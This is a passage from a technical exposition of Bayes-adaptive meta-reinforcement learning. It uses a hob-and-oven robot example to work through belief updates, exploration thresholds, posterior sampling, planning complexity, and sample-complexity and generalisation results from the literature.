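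$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{6}{13} \approx 0.46,$$

and a second lit clock raises it to $12/19$, or about 0.63. A robot that used the hob at the first dinner could thus come to think the oven probably good without ever switching it on. (The timing of a reset can be evidence too if episodes end early in some tasks and not in others. That evidence is about the dynamics and has nothing to do with where the next episode starts.)

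The product also does not depend on the order of events. A burnt dinner in the first episode counts as much as one in the ninth, and a reset does not reduce the weight of earlier evidence.

### Why state, belief and time left are enough

We can now see why the belief can replace the history. Given the state $s$, the belief $b$ and an action $a$, the expected reward and the probability of the next state within an episode are

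$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, R_M(s,a), \qquad T^+(s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a),$$

with $P_{0,M}(s')$ replacing $P_M(s' \mid s,a)$ at a reset. The next belief follows by calculation from $b$, $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. Two histories that lead to the same state and belief, with the same time left, therefore offer the same prospects for every plan. The agent loses nothing by treating them alike.

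This turns the POMDP into the fully observed Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state is the pair $(s,b)$ and whose horizon is $H^+ = N \times H$. Zintgraf and colleagues call the pair a hyper-state.

When the reward depends on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$, the order of the belief updates matters. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) gives the right order: the agent updates its belief on $s'$, uses the result to predict the reward, then updates again on the reward itself. Suppose a robot is in one of two equally likely kitchens. A certain action takes it left in the first and right in the second, and each kitchen gives a reward of 1 for ending up on the side to which it sends the robot. The reward is therefore always 1. If the robot has arrived on the left but predicts its reward with the belief it held before moving, it predicts $\tfrac12$. The formula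 in Humplik and colleagues' appendix has this flaw, though it does no harm when the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$, as it does here, or when all tasks have the same dynamics.

Humplik and colleagues write the optimal policy as a function of state and belief alone. That is right for their objective, an endless discounted sum, in which the future always looks equally long. A meta-episode ends, so the agent must also know how much of it remains. Let $\ell$ be the number of steps left, from $NH$ down to 0, and let $V_\ell(s,b)$ be the highest expected return from that point on. The Bellman equation, which defines the value of each situation through the values of those that can follow it, is

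$$V_\ell(s, b) = \max_a \sum_M b(M) \left[ w_\ell\, R_M(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_M^{(\ell)}(s' \mid s, a)\; V_{\ell-1}(s', b') \right], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after seeing the reward $R_M(s,a)$ and the state $s'$. The weight $w_\ell$ is 1 if the current reward counts and 0 in a free exploration episode. $P_M^{(\ell)}$ is the task's own dynamics within an episode and its start distribution at a reset, which follows the current step whenever $\ell - 1$ is a positive multiple of $H$. (If episodes can end early, the episode number and the step within the episode have to take the place of $\ell$.)

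An action that brings useful evidence scores well because it leads to beliefs $b'$ with higher values; the equation has no separate reward for exploration. As Zintgraf and colleagues put it, the agent explores only insofar as this raises its expected return within the horizon, so an optimal agent may end a meta-episode with much about its task still unknown.

The maximum stands outside the sum over tasks, so the agent has to choose one action for all the tasks it still considers possible. If we moved the maximum inside the sum, each task would get its own best action, and the result would be the average return of the oracle. For a single dinner, the agent gets $\max(0.5, 0.3) = 0.5$ and the oracle gets $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

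### How many dinners make the oven worth trying

In the kitchen, with no clock, every episode is one step long and there is only one state. The belief reduces to a single number $p$, the probability that the oven is good. With $n$ dinners left,

$$V_n(p) = \max\left\{\, 0.5 + V_{n-1}(p), \;\; p\,\big(1 + V_{n-1}(1)\big) + (1-p)\, V_{n-1}(0) \right\}.$$

The first option is the hob and the second the oven. Once the robot knows the oven it simply takes the better option every time, so $V_n(1) = n$ and $V_n(0) = n/2$. We can now work backwards from the last dinner with $p = 0.3$:

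- With one dinner left, the hob earns 0.5 and the oven 0.3, so $V_1 = 0.5$.
- With two left, the hob gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$ and the oven $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, so $V_2 = 1.0$.
- With three left, the hob gives $0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5$ and the oven $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1.0 = 1.6$, so $V_3 = 1.6$.

The belief is 0.3 at the start in all three cases. Only the number of dinners differs, and the best action changes with it.

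Trying the oven first and then choosing the better option earns $0.3 + 0.65(N-1)$ over $N$ dinners, against $0.5N$ for staying with the hob. The difference is

$$-0.2 + 0.15\,(N-1).$$

Trying the oven at the first dinner lowers the expected reward for that dinner by 0.2. There is a 30% chance that the oven is good, in which case the robot can earn an extra 0.5 at each later dinner, for an average gain of 0.15 per dinner. It takes two later dinners to make up for the initial loss. If the robot is going to try the oven, it should do so at the first dinner, because using the hob gives it no new information and each dinner of delay loses an expected 0.15.

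For a general $p$, the Bellman equation has the solution

$$V_n(p) = \max\left\{ \frac{n}{2}, \;\; \frac{n-1}{2} + \frac{n+1}{2}\,p \right\},$$

and the two expressions are equal at $p = 1/(n+1)$. Exploration pays when the chance of a good oven exceeds this. With one dinner the chance has to be above one half, with three dinners above a quarter, and with 99 dinners above one in a hundred.

So a longer meta-episode justifies exploring at lower odds of success, and by the same rule exploration becomes less worthwhile as a meta-episode nears its end. The example with one oven can't show this second effect, because the robot either tries the oven at the first dinner or never does. Suppose the kitchen has plenty of unfamiliar appliances, each good with probability 0.3 independently of the others, and the robot has five dinners. It should try a new appliance at each of the first three dinners until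 it finds a good one. If all three are bad, it should use the hob for the last two dinners, even though the next appliance is as likely to be good as the first was.

This is also why the agent needs to know $N$. If $N$ is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6 and the robot doesn't know which, its best policy is to try the oven first, for an average total of 1.925. A robot that knows $N$ stays with the hob when $N$ is 1 or 2, and averages about 1.967. The gain is small here because exploring too much in a short meta-episode lowers the total only slightly.

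### Discounts, free episodes and the wrong horizon

Suppose the dinners never end, but each counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The extra 0.15 now arrives at every later dinner with a shrinking weight, so trying the oven pays if

$$0.15 \times \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma} > 0.2, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

For a general $p$ the condition is $p > (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. This is the earlier threshold $1/(N+1)$ with $N$ replaced by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so for this decision a discounted run is equivalent to a fixed number of episodes. At $\gamma = 4/7$ that number is two and a third, which fits with the hob being the better choice for two dinners and the oven for three.

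Here $\gamma$ applies once per episode. Many implementations discount at every step instead, which compounds over long episodes. If each dinner took 250 steps, the robot should try the oven only if the discount per step exceeded about 0.998. At the 0.99 that Duan and colleagues used, an agent that optimised this objective perfectly would always use the hob.

Exploration episodes whose reward doesn't count have the opposite effect and favour exploring, as they did in the saucepan kitchen. If there are two dinners and only the second counts, the 0.2 lost by trying the oven at the first doesn't matter. Trying it gives an expected reward of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ at the second dinner, compared with 0.5 for not trying it. When both dinners count, staying with the hob is better, because the 0.2 loss exceeds the 0.15 gain.

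An agent that is optimal for one horizon can therefore do badly at another. Suppose outer learning has produced an optimal agent for $N = 2$, which always uses the hob. If it keeps doing so for 100 dinners in one kitchen, it earns 50, whereas trying the oven first would earn $0.3 + 0.65 \times 99 = 64.65$. More experience in the kitchen doesn't help, because using the hob leaves the belief at 0.3. Replanning before each dinner wouldn't help either if the agent always looked only two dinners ahead.

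The opposite error, planning for too long a horizon, loses much less reward in this example. A perfect agent for $N = 100$ tries the oven first. If it gets only one dinner, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, and this loss of 0.2 is the most it can lose from having too few dinners. An agent with too short a horizon loses another 0.15 with every dinner. The asymmetry depends on exploration being a single trial that loses little reward, so a long training horizon is not necessarily safer in other problems. The experiments on horizons address whether trained networks behave like these ideal agents.

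### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is a common shortcut. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one task from its belief and acts as if it were the true task until the episode ends, then updates the belief and draws again. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that this is far easier to compute, since the agent only plans for an ordinary MDP.

In the kitchen, a posterior-sampling robot imagines a good oven with probability 0.3 and then uses the oven. Otherwise it imagines a bad one and uses the hob, which leaves its belief where it was. Let $W_n$ be its expected total over $n$ dinners. Then

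$$W_n = 0.3\,\big(0.3 + 0.65(n-1)\big) + 0.7\,\big(0.5 + W_{n-1}\big), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

which gives 0.44, 0.943 and 1.4901 for one, two and three dinners.

| Dinners $N$ | Hob every time | Oven first, then the better | Posterior sampling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 2.60 |
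| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 64.65 | 64.30 | 65.00 |

With three dinners, posterior sampling earns about 1.49, slightly less than never exploring. The method ignores how much time is left. It delays trying the oven when there is plenty of time to use the result, and it still tries the oven with probability 0.3 at the last dinner, when the information is useless.

Posterior sampling's regret is $0.7\,(1 - 0.7^N)$, which never exceeds 0.7. The optimal agent's regret is 0.35 for any $N$ of three or more. Over 100 dinners the gap between the two is half a percent of the total, so posterior sampling is a reasonable choice only for long runs.

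The gap can be much larger when one episode could test many possibilities. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot looking for the stove along a curved counter. An optimal robot walks along the counter, and if a reset interrupts it, it resumes the search where it left off. A posterior-sampling robot picks one spot and goes to it, and if the stove isn't there, it waits for the next episode to pick another. If there are 12 equally likely spots and an episode is long enough to pass them all, the optimal robot finds the stove in the first episode. The posterior-sampling robot needs 6.5 episodes on average if it crosses the floor straight to its chosen spot, because it then checks only one spot per episode.

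Zintgraf and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small grid with a hidden goal, using six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the oracle from the second episode on, while posterior sampling took until the sixth. Posterior sampling is slower because it commits to one guess for an entire episode. It never plans a search within an episode, because the optimal policy for any sampled task is to go straight to that task's goal.

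### Mistakes that a reset does not undo

In all these calculations, a burnt dinner ruins only that dinner. The reset provides fresh ingredients and a clean oven, and the robot keeps what it learned. A bad experiment can therefore lose the agent no more than the reward it could have earned in the rest of that episode, while the benefit of the experiment grows with the number of episodes left.

The balance changes if the damage lasts. Suppose a bad oven harms the wiring, so that after the trial the hob earns only $0.5 - d$ at every later dinner. In bad kitchens the robot now loses $d$ per dinner for the rest of the meta-episode, and the advantage of trying the oven becomes

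$$-0.2 + (0.15 - 0.7d)(N-1).$$

With $d = 0.1$, the robot needs four dinners instead of three to make the trial worthwhile. Once $d$ reaches $3/14$, or about 0.21, the gain per later dinner is zero or negative, and the robot should not try the oven however long it stays. If the bad oven wrecks the hob completely, exploring earns $0.3N$ against $0.5N$, so the loss grows with the horizon. In that case, the trial is not worthwhile even when exploration episodes are free. If only the second of two dinners counts, trying the oven earns 0.3 and leaving it alone earns 0.5.

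To model this, we must let something in the environment persist through the reset. The start state of the next episode must depend on the state in which the last one ended, so $P_{0,M}(s')$ becomes $P_{0,M}(s' \mid s, a)$ in the transition rule, the belief update and the Bellman equation. If the robot cannot see the damage, its belief must cover the condition of the wiring as well as which kitchen it is in. The method is the same, but the rule that more episodes justify more exploration no longer holds.

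The assumption of perfect resets matters in real applications. A simulator can restore any start state, but Beck and colleagues note that a robot in a customer's home risks damaging the kitchen with every action. An agent that learned to explore under perfect resets has been optimised for an environment where each reset undoes any damage it caused.

### The cost of exact planning

The Bellman equation gives the optimal policy in principle. We could solve it by hand for the oven because the robot could hold only three beliefs: 0.3, 1 and 0. In general, each pair of action and outcome may lead to a new belief. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are $8^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, or about $10^{18}$, and many of them may end in different beliefs.

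Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an algorithm can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem if the agent observes the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent observes it only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and complexity theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them. Rewriting the POMDP as a fully observed Bayes-adaptive MDP does not avoid this difficulty, because the new state space, which includes the agent's beliefs, can be exponentially larger than the original description.

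In meta-reinforcement learning, the hidden part of the problem never changes and the agent sees everything else, but these restrictions don't make planning easy. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) studied this structure as the "hidden model MDP", in which one model from a finite list governs a visible state and the agent does not know which. The paper proved that deciding whether any policy achieves a given value over a finite horizon is still PSPACE-complete.

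Chadès and colleagues start their proof from a guessing game that was already known to be hard. One of several possible worlds is real, and a player must name it after asking a limited number of questions, whose answers can be random. They turn the game into a hidden model MDP by making each world a model, each question an action and each answer a visible state. The final action names a world and earns the reward if the name is right. A planner that could solve every hidden model MDP quickly could therefore also choose the best questions quickly.

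The result also applies to meta-reinforcement learning, despite two differences. In Chadès and colleagues' model, the agent updates its belief from state changes alone, whereas a meta-reinforcement learning agent also learns from rewards. But seeing rewards does not help the agent in the game, because no reward before the last step has to depend on the hidden world. The construction also has no resets, but allowing them cannot make the general problem easier, because a general planner must also handle meta-episodes with a single long episode.

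A conservation problem motivated the work. The managers of a threatened population of Gouldian finches in northern Australia could choose among four actions against threats such as fire, grazing and feral cats. Four experts each supplied a model of how the birds would respond. If the population was lost, the managers could not reset and try again, and they had no second population to experiment on.

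Even tiny versions of this problem were hard to solve exactly. On the smaller version, with two visible states and four models, a standard exact method took 349 seconds to reach a horizon of five steps, and a variant that treats the visible part of the state separately took 107 seconds. These methods represent the value function as the maximum of linear pieces, one for each plan that might be best for some belief. The oven problem needs only two pieces at any horizon, the two expressions inside the maximum in $V_n(p)$. The finch problem needed 3,753 pieces after five steps with the standard method and 2,052 with the variant.

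A larger version has 81 visible states but only two models. On this version, the variant planned four steps ahead in 0.6 seconds, while the standard method took 704 seconds. An approximate solver that works only on a sample of beliefs converged to within 0.001 in 19 seconds, but had not done so after half an hour on the smaller version, which has four models. Uncertainty among four models was evidently harder to handle than a large visible state with two models. Peron (2017), in *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, also reports very slow convergence on all but trivial problems with a fixed hidden model.

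PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and particular families of problems can be easy, as the approximate solver's success with two models illustrates. In general, though, even finding a nearly optimal policy can be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. That result is about POMDPs in general, so it leaves open whether the same is true when the hidden part is fixed.

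All these planners also start with a list of the possible tasks and a correct model of each. Zintgraf and colleagues observe that we typically do not know what form the models should take, and that planning is usually intractable even with the correct belief. Agents for such problems therefore learn from sampled tasks instead.

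## What is assumed about the tasks, and what is proved when it fails

Learning from sampled tasks works only if the sample is informative about the tasks the agent will face later. The formulation so far has relied on six assumptions:

- All tasks have the same states and the same actions.
- Each task is an independent draw from one distribution $p(M)$.
- The task stays the same for the whole meta-episode.
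- Interaction can tell the tasks apart.
- The training sample contains enough tasks.
- Test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks.

Most of the relevant theorems concern latent MDPs. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent MDP as a finite list of $L$ MDPs that share states and actions, with a probability for each MDP. This is the POMDP built above with a finite number of tasks. An "episode" of a latent MDP is a whole meta-episode here, so the results below are restated for meta-episodes of $H^+$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions.

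### Related models and their names

This model has many names. Kwon and colleagues list hidden-model MDP, multitask reinforcement learning, contextual MDP and concurrent MDP, and *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) adds hidden-parameter MDP. "Contextual MDP" is the most likely to mislead, because the context is hidden in both of these papers, while *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) uses the name for a problem in which the agent sees a label that identifies the task.

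| Model | What differs between tasks | What the agent cannot see | Can the hidden part change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP, as Tamar and colleagues use the name | rewards and dynamics | nothing, since the task's label is visible | nothing is hidden |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | a few numbers that determine the dynamics | those numbers | no |
| Latent MDP | rewards, dynamics and start states, from a finite list | which MDP it is in | no |
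| Mixed-observability MDP | one component of the state can play the role of the task | that component | yes |
| Meta-POMDP | rewards, dynamics, start states and observations | the task and the state within it | the state changes, the task does not |

All of these models assume that tasks share the same states and actions. Formally this is a mild restriction. If some kitchens have gas hobs and others induction hobs, we can merge the two lists of states, and a robot that sees a flame then knows something about its kitchen. But theorems for finite state sets treat the states as unrelated, so nothing the robot learns about gas carries over to induction. A hidden-parameter model relates the states to each other, because the same few numbers affect the dynamics in all of them.

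*Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduces the meta-POMDP, in which the agent needs a joint belief over the task and the state. At a reset, the belief about the state returns to the start distribution, while the belief about the task carries over.

The two halves of such a belief can depend on each other. Suppose the robot starts in the dark in front of one of the two cabinets, reaches inside and finds the pan. Either the robot and the pan are both on the left or they are both on the right, with probability one half each. A glimpse of the window beside the left cabinet would settle both questions at once. Separate probabilities for the robot's position and the pan's would give all four combinations equal probability. The learned belief of Akuzawa and colleagues consists of two such separate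 estimates. Their network computes both from the whole history at every step, so a later glimpse can still correct them. Until then, the policy receives the same input whether or not the two unknowns are connected, so it cannot take into account how useful the glimpse would be.

### A task that stays fixed

In a mixed-observability MDP the hidden part may change, and the belief update needs one more step to allow for this. Suppose that between dinners somebody moves the pan to the other cabinet with probability $q$. A robot that found the pan on the left $k$ resets ago should now believe it is there with probability

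$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (1 - 2q)^k.$$

If $q = 0.1$, this is 0.9 after one reset and about 0.55 after ten. If $q = 0$, it stays at 1, and if $q = \tfrac12$, memory is useless after the first reset.

So a changing task needs less memory, and some guarantees for agents with short memories depend on change. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, study policies that see only the last $m$ observations and the actions between them. They assume that every action can lead from any of the $S$ hidden states to any other in one step, with probability at least $\alpha$, and that every observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every state. The loss from forgetting everything older is then at most

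$$\frac{4\,(1 - S\alpha\beta)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. In meta-reinforcement learning the hidden state includes the task, and no action leads from one task to another. That makes $\alpha$ zero. The bound is then $4/(1-\gamma)^2$ for any $m$, which is more than the largest loss possible.

This does not prove that short memory always fails, because with the two cabinets, a robot that remembers only its last attempt can stay with a door that worked and leave one that did not. Short memory can fail with the oven, because dinners cooked on the hob give no evidence about it. Once the robot forgets a burnt dinner, its memory is the same as that of a robot that never tried the oven, so a fixed rule that tries the oven in that situation will keep burning dinners.

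### Tasks that look alike

Suppose every kitchen has a safe with ten buttons, and the robot may press two in a row. After the first press, a lamp turns green or amber. Half of the kitchens are "green": one special button turns the lamp green and the other nine turn it amber. In the other half, the "amber" kitchens, the colours are swapped. The safe opens only in green kitchens, and only if the robot presses the special button and then the correct second one. Both buttons are the same in every kitchen, so the robot could learn them once.

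If the robot doesn't know which type of kitchen it is in, every button turns the lamp green half the time, so the robot can't use the lamp to identify the special button. It has to search all 100 pairs, and must try each several times because the right pair works in only half of the kitchens. If the robot is told the type of kitchen after each attempt, it can sort its records by type, find the special button in about ten kitchens, and then search ten second buttons.

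Kwon and colleagues prove that this difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. For some latent MDPs, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes a number of meta-episodes of at least the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{SA}{L}\right)^{L}.$$

The abstract gives $(SA)^L$, but the theorem divides $SA$ by $L$ before taking the power. With 15 states, 4 actions and 6 tasks, the theorem's expression is $10^6/\varepsilon^2$. Every task in the construction has deterministic transitions, and a wrong sequence of $L$ actions gives no reward or information.

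A reset can remove the obstacle in the safe example. If the robot gets two attempts in the same kitchen, it can press a different button first each time. The lamp shows two different colours only if one of the buttons is special. Five kitchens are then enough to test all ten buttons. The theorem covers all latent MDPs, including those whose meta-episodes allow no second attempt, which can be much harder than a typical problem with several episodes per task.

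A label that arrives after the meta-episode also removes the exponential cost. With such labels, Kwon and colleagues prove that the total regret over $E$ meta-episodes is at most of the order of

$$H^+ S \sqrt{L A H^+ E},$$

with no condition on how much the tasks differ. The regret per meta-episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{E}$. Their algorithm estimates each task from the records that belong to it and adds a bonus for what it has rarely tried. The guarantee is relative to a separate planner that turns the estimates into a policy, and this is where the hardness of planning comes back in.

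A simulator usually provides these labels during training because its own code draws each task. The learning algorithm can therefore use the task's identity, even though the agent's policy must not depend on it at test time. The exponential lower bound matters more when the tasks are people, such as patients or website visitors, and nobody can tell afterwards which type each person was.

### How long it takes to recognise a task

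Without labels, the learner has to recognise the task from the meta-episode. A common sufficient condition is strong separation, which requires that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two tasks differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if an action leads left with probability 0.6 in one task and 0.4 in another, and right otherwise, the total variation is 0.2.

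For tasks like these, Chen and colleagues bound the probability of naming the wrong task after $W$ steps, when the observer knows all the tasks and picks the most probable one:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong task}) \le L \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 (W-1)\right).$$

With ten tasks and $\delta = 0.2$, 347 steps are enough for an error below 1%. Making the tasks more similar by halving $\delta$ raises this to 1,383 steps, whereas increasing the number of tasks from ten to a thousand raises it only to 577.

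The same quantity is close to a threshold for learning. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns every strongly separated family from a polynomial number of meta-episodes needs a horizon of at least the order of $\log(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$. Their own algorithm succeeds once

$$H^+ \ge \frac{10 \log\!\big(LS/(\varepsilon\delta)\big) + C}{\delta^2}$$

for some constant $C$. Kwon and colleagues had needed a horizon that grows as $1/\delta^4$, together with a good first estimate of every task. In a small test of theirs with seven tasks, learning from random first estimates got stuck at a poor policy, while good first estimates worked as well as labels.

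The lower bound comes from taking a hard problem and adding a signal that satisfies the separation condition but is useless at first. Suppose the fridge in every kitchen hums in its own pattern, and any two patterns differ enough to satisfy the condition. Until the robot has listened long enough to recognise an individual fridge, the green kitchens as a group produce nearly the same mixture of sounds as the amber ones, so the safe is as hard to open as it was without the hum.

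Strong separation is a demanding assumption because it requires every action to be informative. The oven problem has $\delta = 0$, since a dinner cooked on the hob is the same in every kitchen. In a strongly separated family, the agent would recognise its task whatever it did, so the main question of the previous section, whether to give up reward for information, would hardly arise.

Chen and colleagues also treat weaker conditions. One requires separation only under an optimal policy. This fits the oven example better, since an optimal robot with three or more dinners does try the oven, but the learner must know in advance some exploratory policy that separates the tasks. Another requires that any $w$ steps of experience identify the task with certainty. Learning is then feasible when $H^+ \ge 2w$, but if the horizon is $k$ steps shorter than $2w$, learning can take on the order of $A^{k-1}$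 meta-episodes.

### Known tasks and an unknown draw

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent leaves training with exact knowledge of every task on the list, and ask how much it can still lose while finding out which one it faces. They measure regret in the worst task rather than on average over $p(M)$, so their results don't require tasks to be random draws, only that the test task is on the list.

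This criterion can favour different behaviour. With two dinners, the Bayes-optimal robot stays with the hob. Its regret is 1 in kitchens with a good oven and 0 in the others, or 0.3 on average. A robot that tries the oven first with probability $\tfrac23$ and otherwise uses the hob twice has a regret of $\tfrac13$ in both kinds of kitchen. Its average regret is slightly higher, but its worst-case regret is a third as large, and its strategy does not depend on how common good ovens are.

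With $L$ equally likely tasks, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in any one task is at most $L$ times the worst-case regret of any other policy. This is because its regret in one task cannot exceed its total regret over all tasks, which is $L$ times its average, and no policy has a lower average.

An agent can learn slowly even when it knows the list of possible tasks exactly. Suppose the hob gives a reward of 0.5, and the oven gives 1 with probability either $0.5 + x$ or $0.5 - x$ and otherwise 0. The agent needs roughly $1/x^2$ dinners to tell which probability is correct, and it loses about $x$ for each wrong choice, so its total regret is about $1/x$. If $x$ is near $1/\sqrt{N}$, the regret over $N$ dinners is of the order of $\sqrt{N}$, the same growth as for an agent with no training on other tasks.

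Mutti and Tamar therefore assume that for every pair of tasks there is at least one state and action where the next-state probabilities differ by $\lambda$ in total (the sum of the absolute differences), and that the agent can reach every state within half an episode on average. This is much weaker than strong separation, because a single revealing action is enough. They adapt an algorithm from earlier work on training in randomised simulators. It picks two candidate tasks, goes to the place where they differ most, samples there repeatedly and drops the less likely candidate. When one candidate remains, it follows that task's optimal policy for good. With $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of the order of

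$$\frac{H L^2 \log(LN)}{\lambda^4}.$$

The logarithm appears because a wrong identification harms all remaining episodes, so the probability of error must be about $1/N$. One factor of $L$ comes from the number of comparisons. The other comes from the agent not knowing which dynamics apply, so it has to try each remaining candidate's route to the revealing place.

Mutti and Tamar also prove a lower bound that grows as $H L \log(N)/\lambda$, and conclude that the algorithm is nearly optimal. This is fair for the growth with $N$, but for 100 tasks and $\lambda = 0.2$ the upper bound is still about 12,500 times the lower one, ignoring logarithms and constants.

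More structure among the tasks removes most of the dependence on $L$. If 100 tasks form ten clusters of ten, and the agent can identify the cluster first, the factor falls from $L^2 = 10{,}000$ to $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. If each test can halve the list of candidates, the factor is about 7. If a few fixed policies can reveal any task, the factor depends only on the number of those policies. Mutti and Tamar's example of such a policy is lighting a torch before exploring unfamiliar terrain in the dark.

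Their agents may change policy only between episodes. This restriction makes little difference over many short episodes, but it prevents any adaptation when the meta-episode is one long episode.

### Too few training tasks

In practice, outer learning uses only a sample of $n$ tasks from $p(M)$. The simplest approach is to find the best history-dependent policy for the sample and hope that it also does well on new tasks. Tamar and colleagues show that this can fail even when $n$ is exponentially large in the horizon.

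The example has one task for every binary number with $H$ digits. As the agent moves through the task, the states it visits very probably reveal the number. The right action at the last step depends on the task. With 20 digits there are about a million tasks. Drawing that many at random, with repeats allowed, misses about 37% of them. On the missed tasks, the agent identifies the number almost perfectly but has never learned which action goes with it. It fails because the tasks have nothing in common from which to infer the right action.

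Like the safe example, this one depends on the agent having only one episode. Tamar and colleagues point out that with $N$ episodes the agent can try an action at the end of the first, see the result and choose correctly from then on. It loses at most one episode's reward, whatever its training sample contained.

Positive results exist for less difficult task families. Tamar and colleagues add a penalty to training that pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. This limits how much any single training task can affect the policy, and therefore how far its performance on new tasks can fall below its performance in training. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, instead estimate the task distribution from the training tasks and train the agent on the estimate.

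We can compare the two guarantees on an example with 100 equally likely tasks, four actions and a meta-episode of 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1. With the penalty strength that Tamar and colleagues suggest, the penalty method needs more than two billion sampled tasks before its bound falls below 20, the largest possible loss. The bound for the estimated distribution falls below 20 at about 860 tasks and guarantees a loss of at most 2 at about 90,000. Both bounds seem to require far more tasks than necessary, since a sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain all hundred tasks.

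When tasks vary continuously, Rimon and colleagues place a small bump of probability around each sampled task, so that the agent also trains on tasks close to those in the sample. If the true density is smooth and $d$ numbers describe a task, the loss shrinks as

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(2+d)}.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks if $d = 1$ and 4,096 times as many if $d = 10$. A general MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 reward levels has $d = 480$ in their parametrisation, which makes the guarantee useless. They also prove a version of the bound in which $d$ is the number of directions in which the tasks actually vary. This version adds an error term for finding those directions.

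Their test problem has only one varying parameter, the goal's position on a semicircle. They trained the VariBAD agent of Zintgraf and colleagues with and without extra tasks from an estimated distribution, and tested it on 50 new goals. With 10 training goals, both versions generalised badly. With 20 and 30, the extra tasks helped modestly, and with 40, the agent trained without them was already near optimal. Forty goals cover a semicircle fairly densely, so this result agrees with the theory's emphasis on dimension, though not with the size of its constants.

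### The wrong distribution

The distribution in training may also differ from the one at test. Let $q$ be the distribution for which the agent is optimal, $p$ the true one, $\mathrm{TV}$ the total variation between them, and $G$ the largest possible return, with returns never negative. Changing the distribution from $q$ to $p$ changes any fixed policy's expected return by at most $G \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. Applying this once to the policy that is optimal for $p$ and once to the agent's own gives

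$$J_p(\pi_p) - J_p(\pi_q) \le 2\, G \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

Rimon and colleagues prove the same result with a constant twice as large. The possible loss grows in proportion to the horizon because $G$ does.

In the oven problem, suppose the robot believes that 20% of ovens are good when the true figure is 30%. With three dinners, it tries the oven only if it believes the chance of a good one is above a quarter, so it uses the hob and earns 1.5 instead of 1.6. This loss of 0.1 is well within the bound of 0.6. With 100 dinners, the robot loses nothing by the same mistake, because both figures are far above the new threshold of 1 in 101. But a robot that believes only 0.5% of ovens are good never tries one, and loses 14.65 of a possible 64.65.

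Posterior sampling responds differently to a wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare posterior sampling under the wrong prior with posterior sampling under the right one, in bandit problems with $N$ choices. They show that the expected totals differ by at most

$$2 N^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p, q) \cdot B,$$

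where $B$ is the largest gap between the average rewards of two actions. The square arises because an error in the prior can affect each of $N$ choices, and each wrong choice can affect everything after it. They prove that in the worst case this growth is unavoidable, and that much the same bound holds for Bayesian POMDPs.

Despite these worst cases, posterior sampling is not always the more fragile method. In the three-dinner example, a posterior-sampling robot with a belief of 20% instead of 30% earns 1.486 instead of 1.490. With 100 dinners and a belief of 0.5%, it has a 0.39 probability of trying the oven at least once and earns about 53.1 on average. The supposedly optimal robot earns 50, because it acts on the same wrong belief and never collects the evidence that would correct it.

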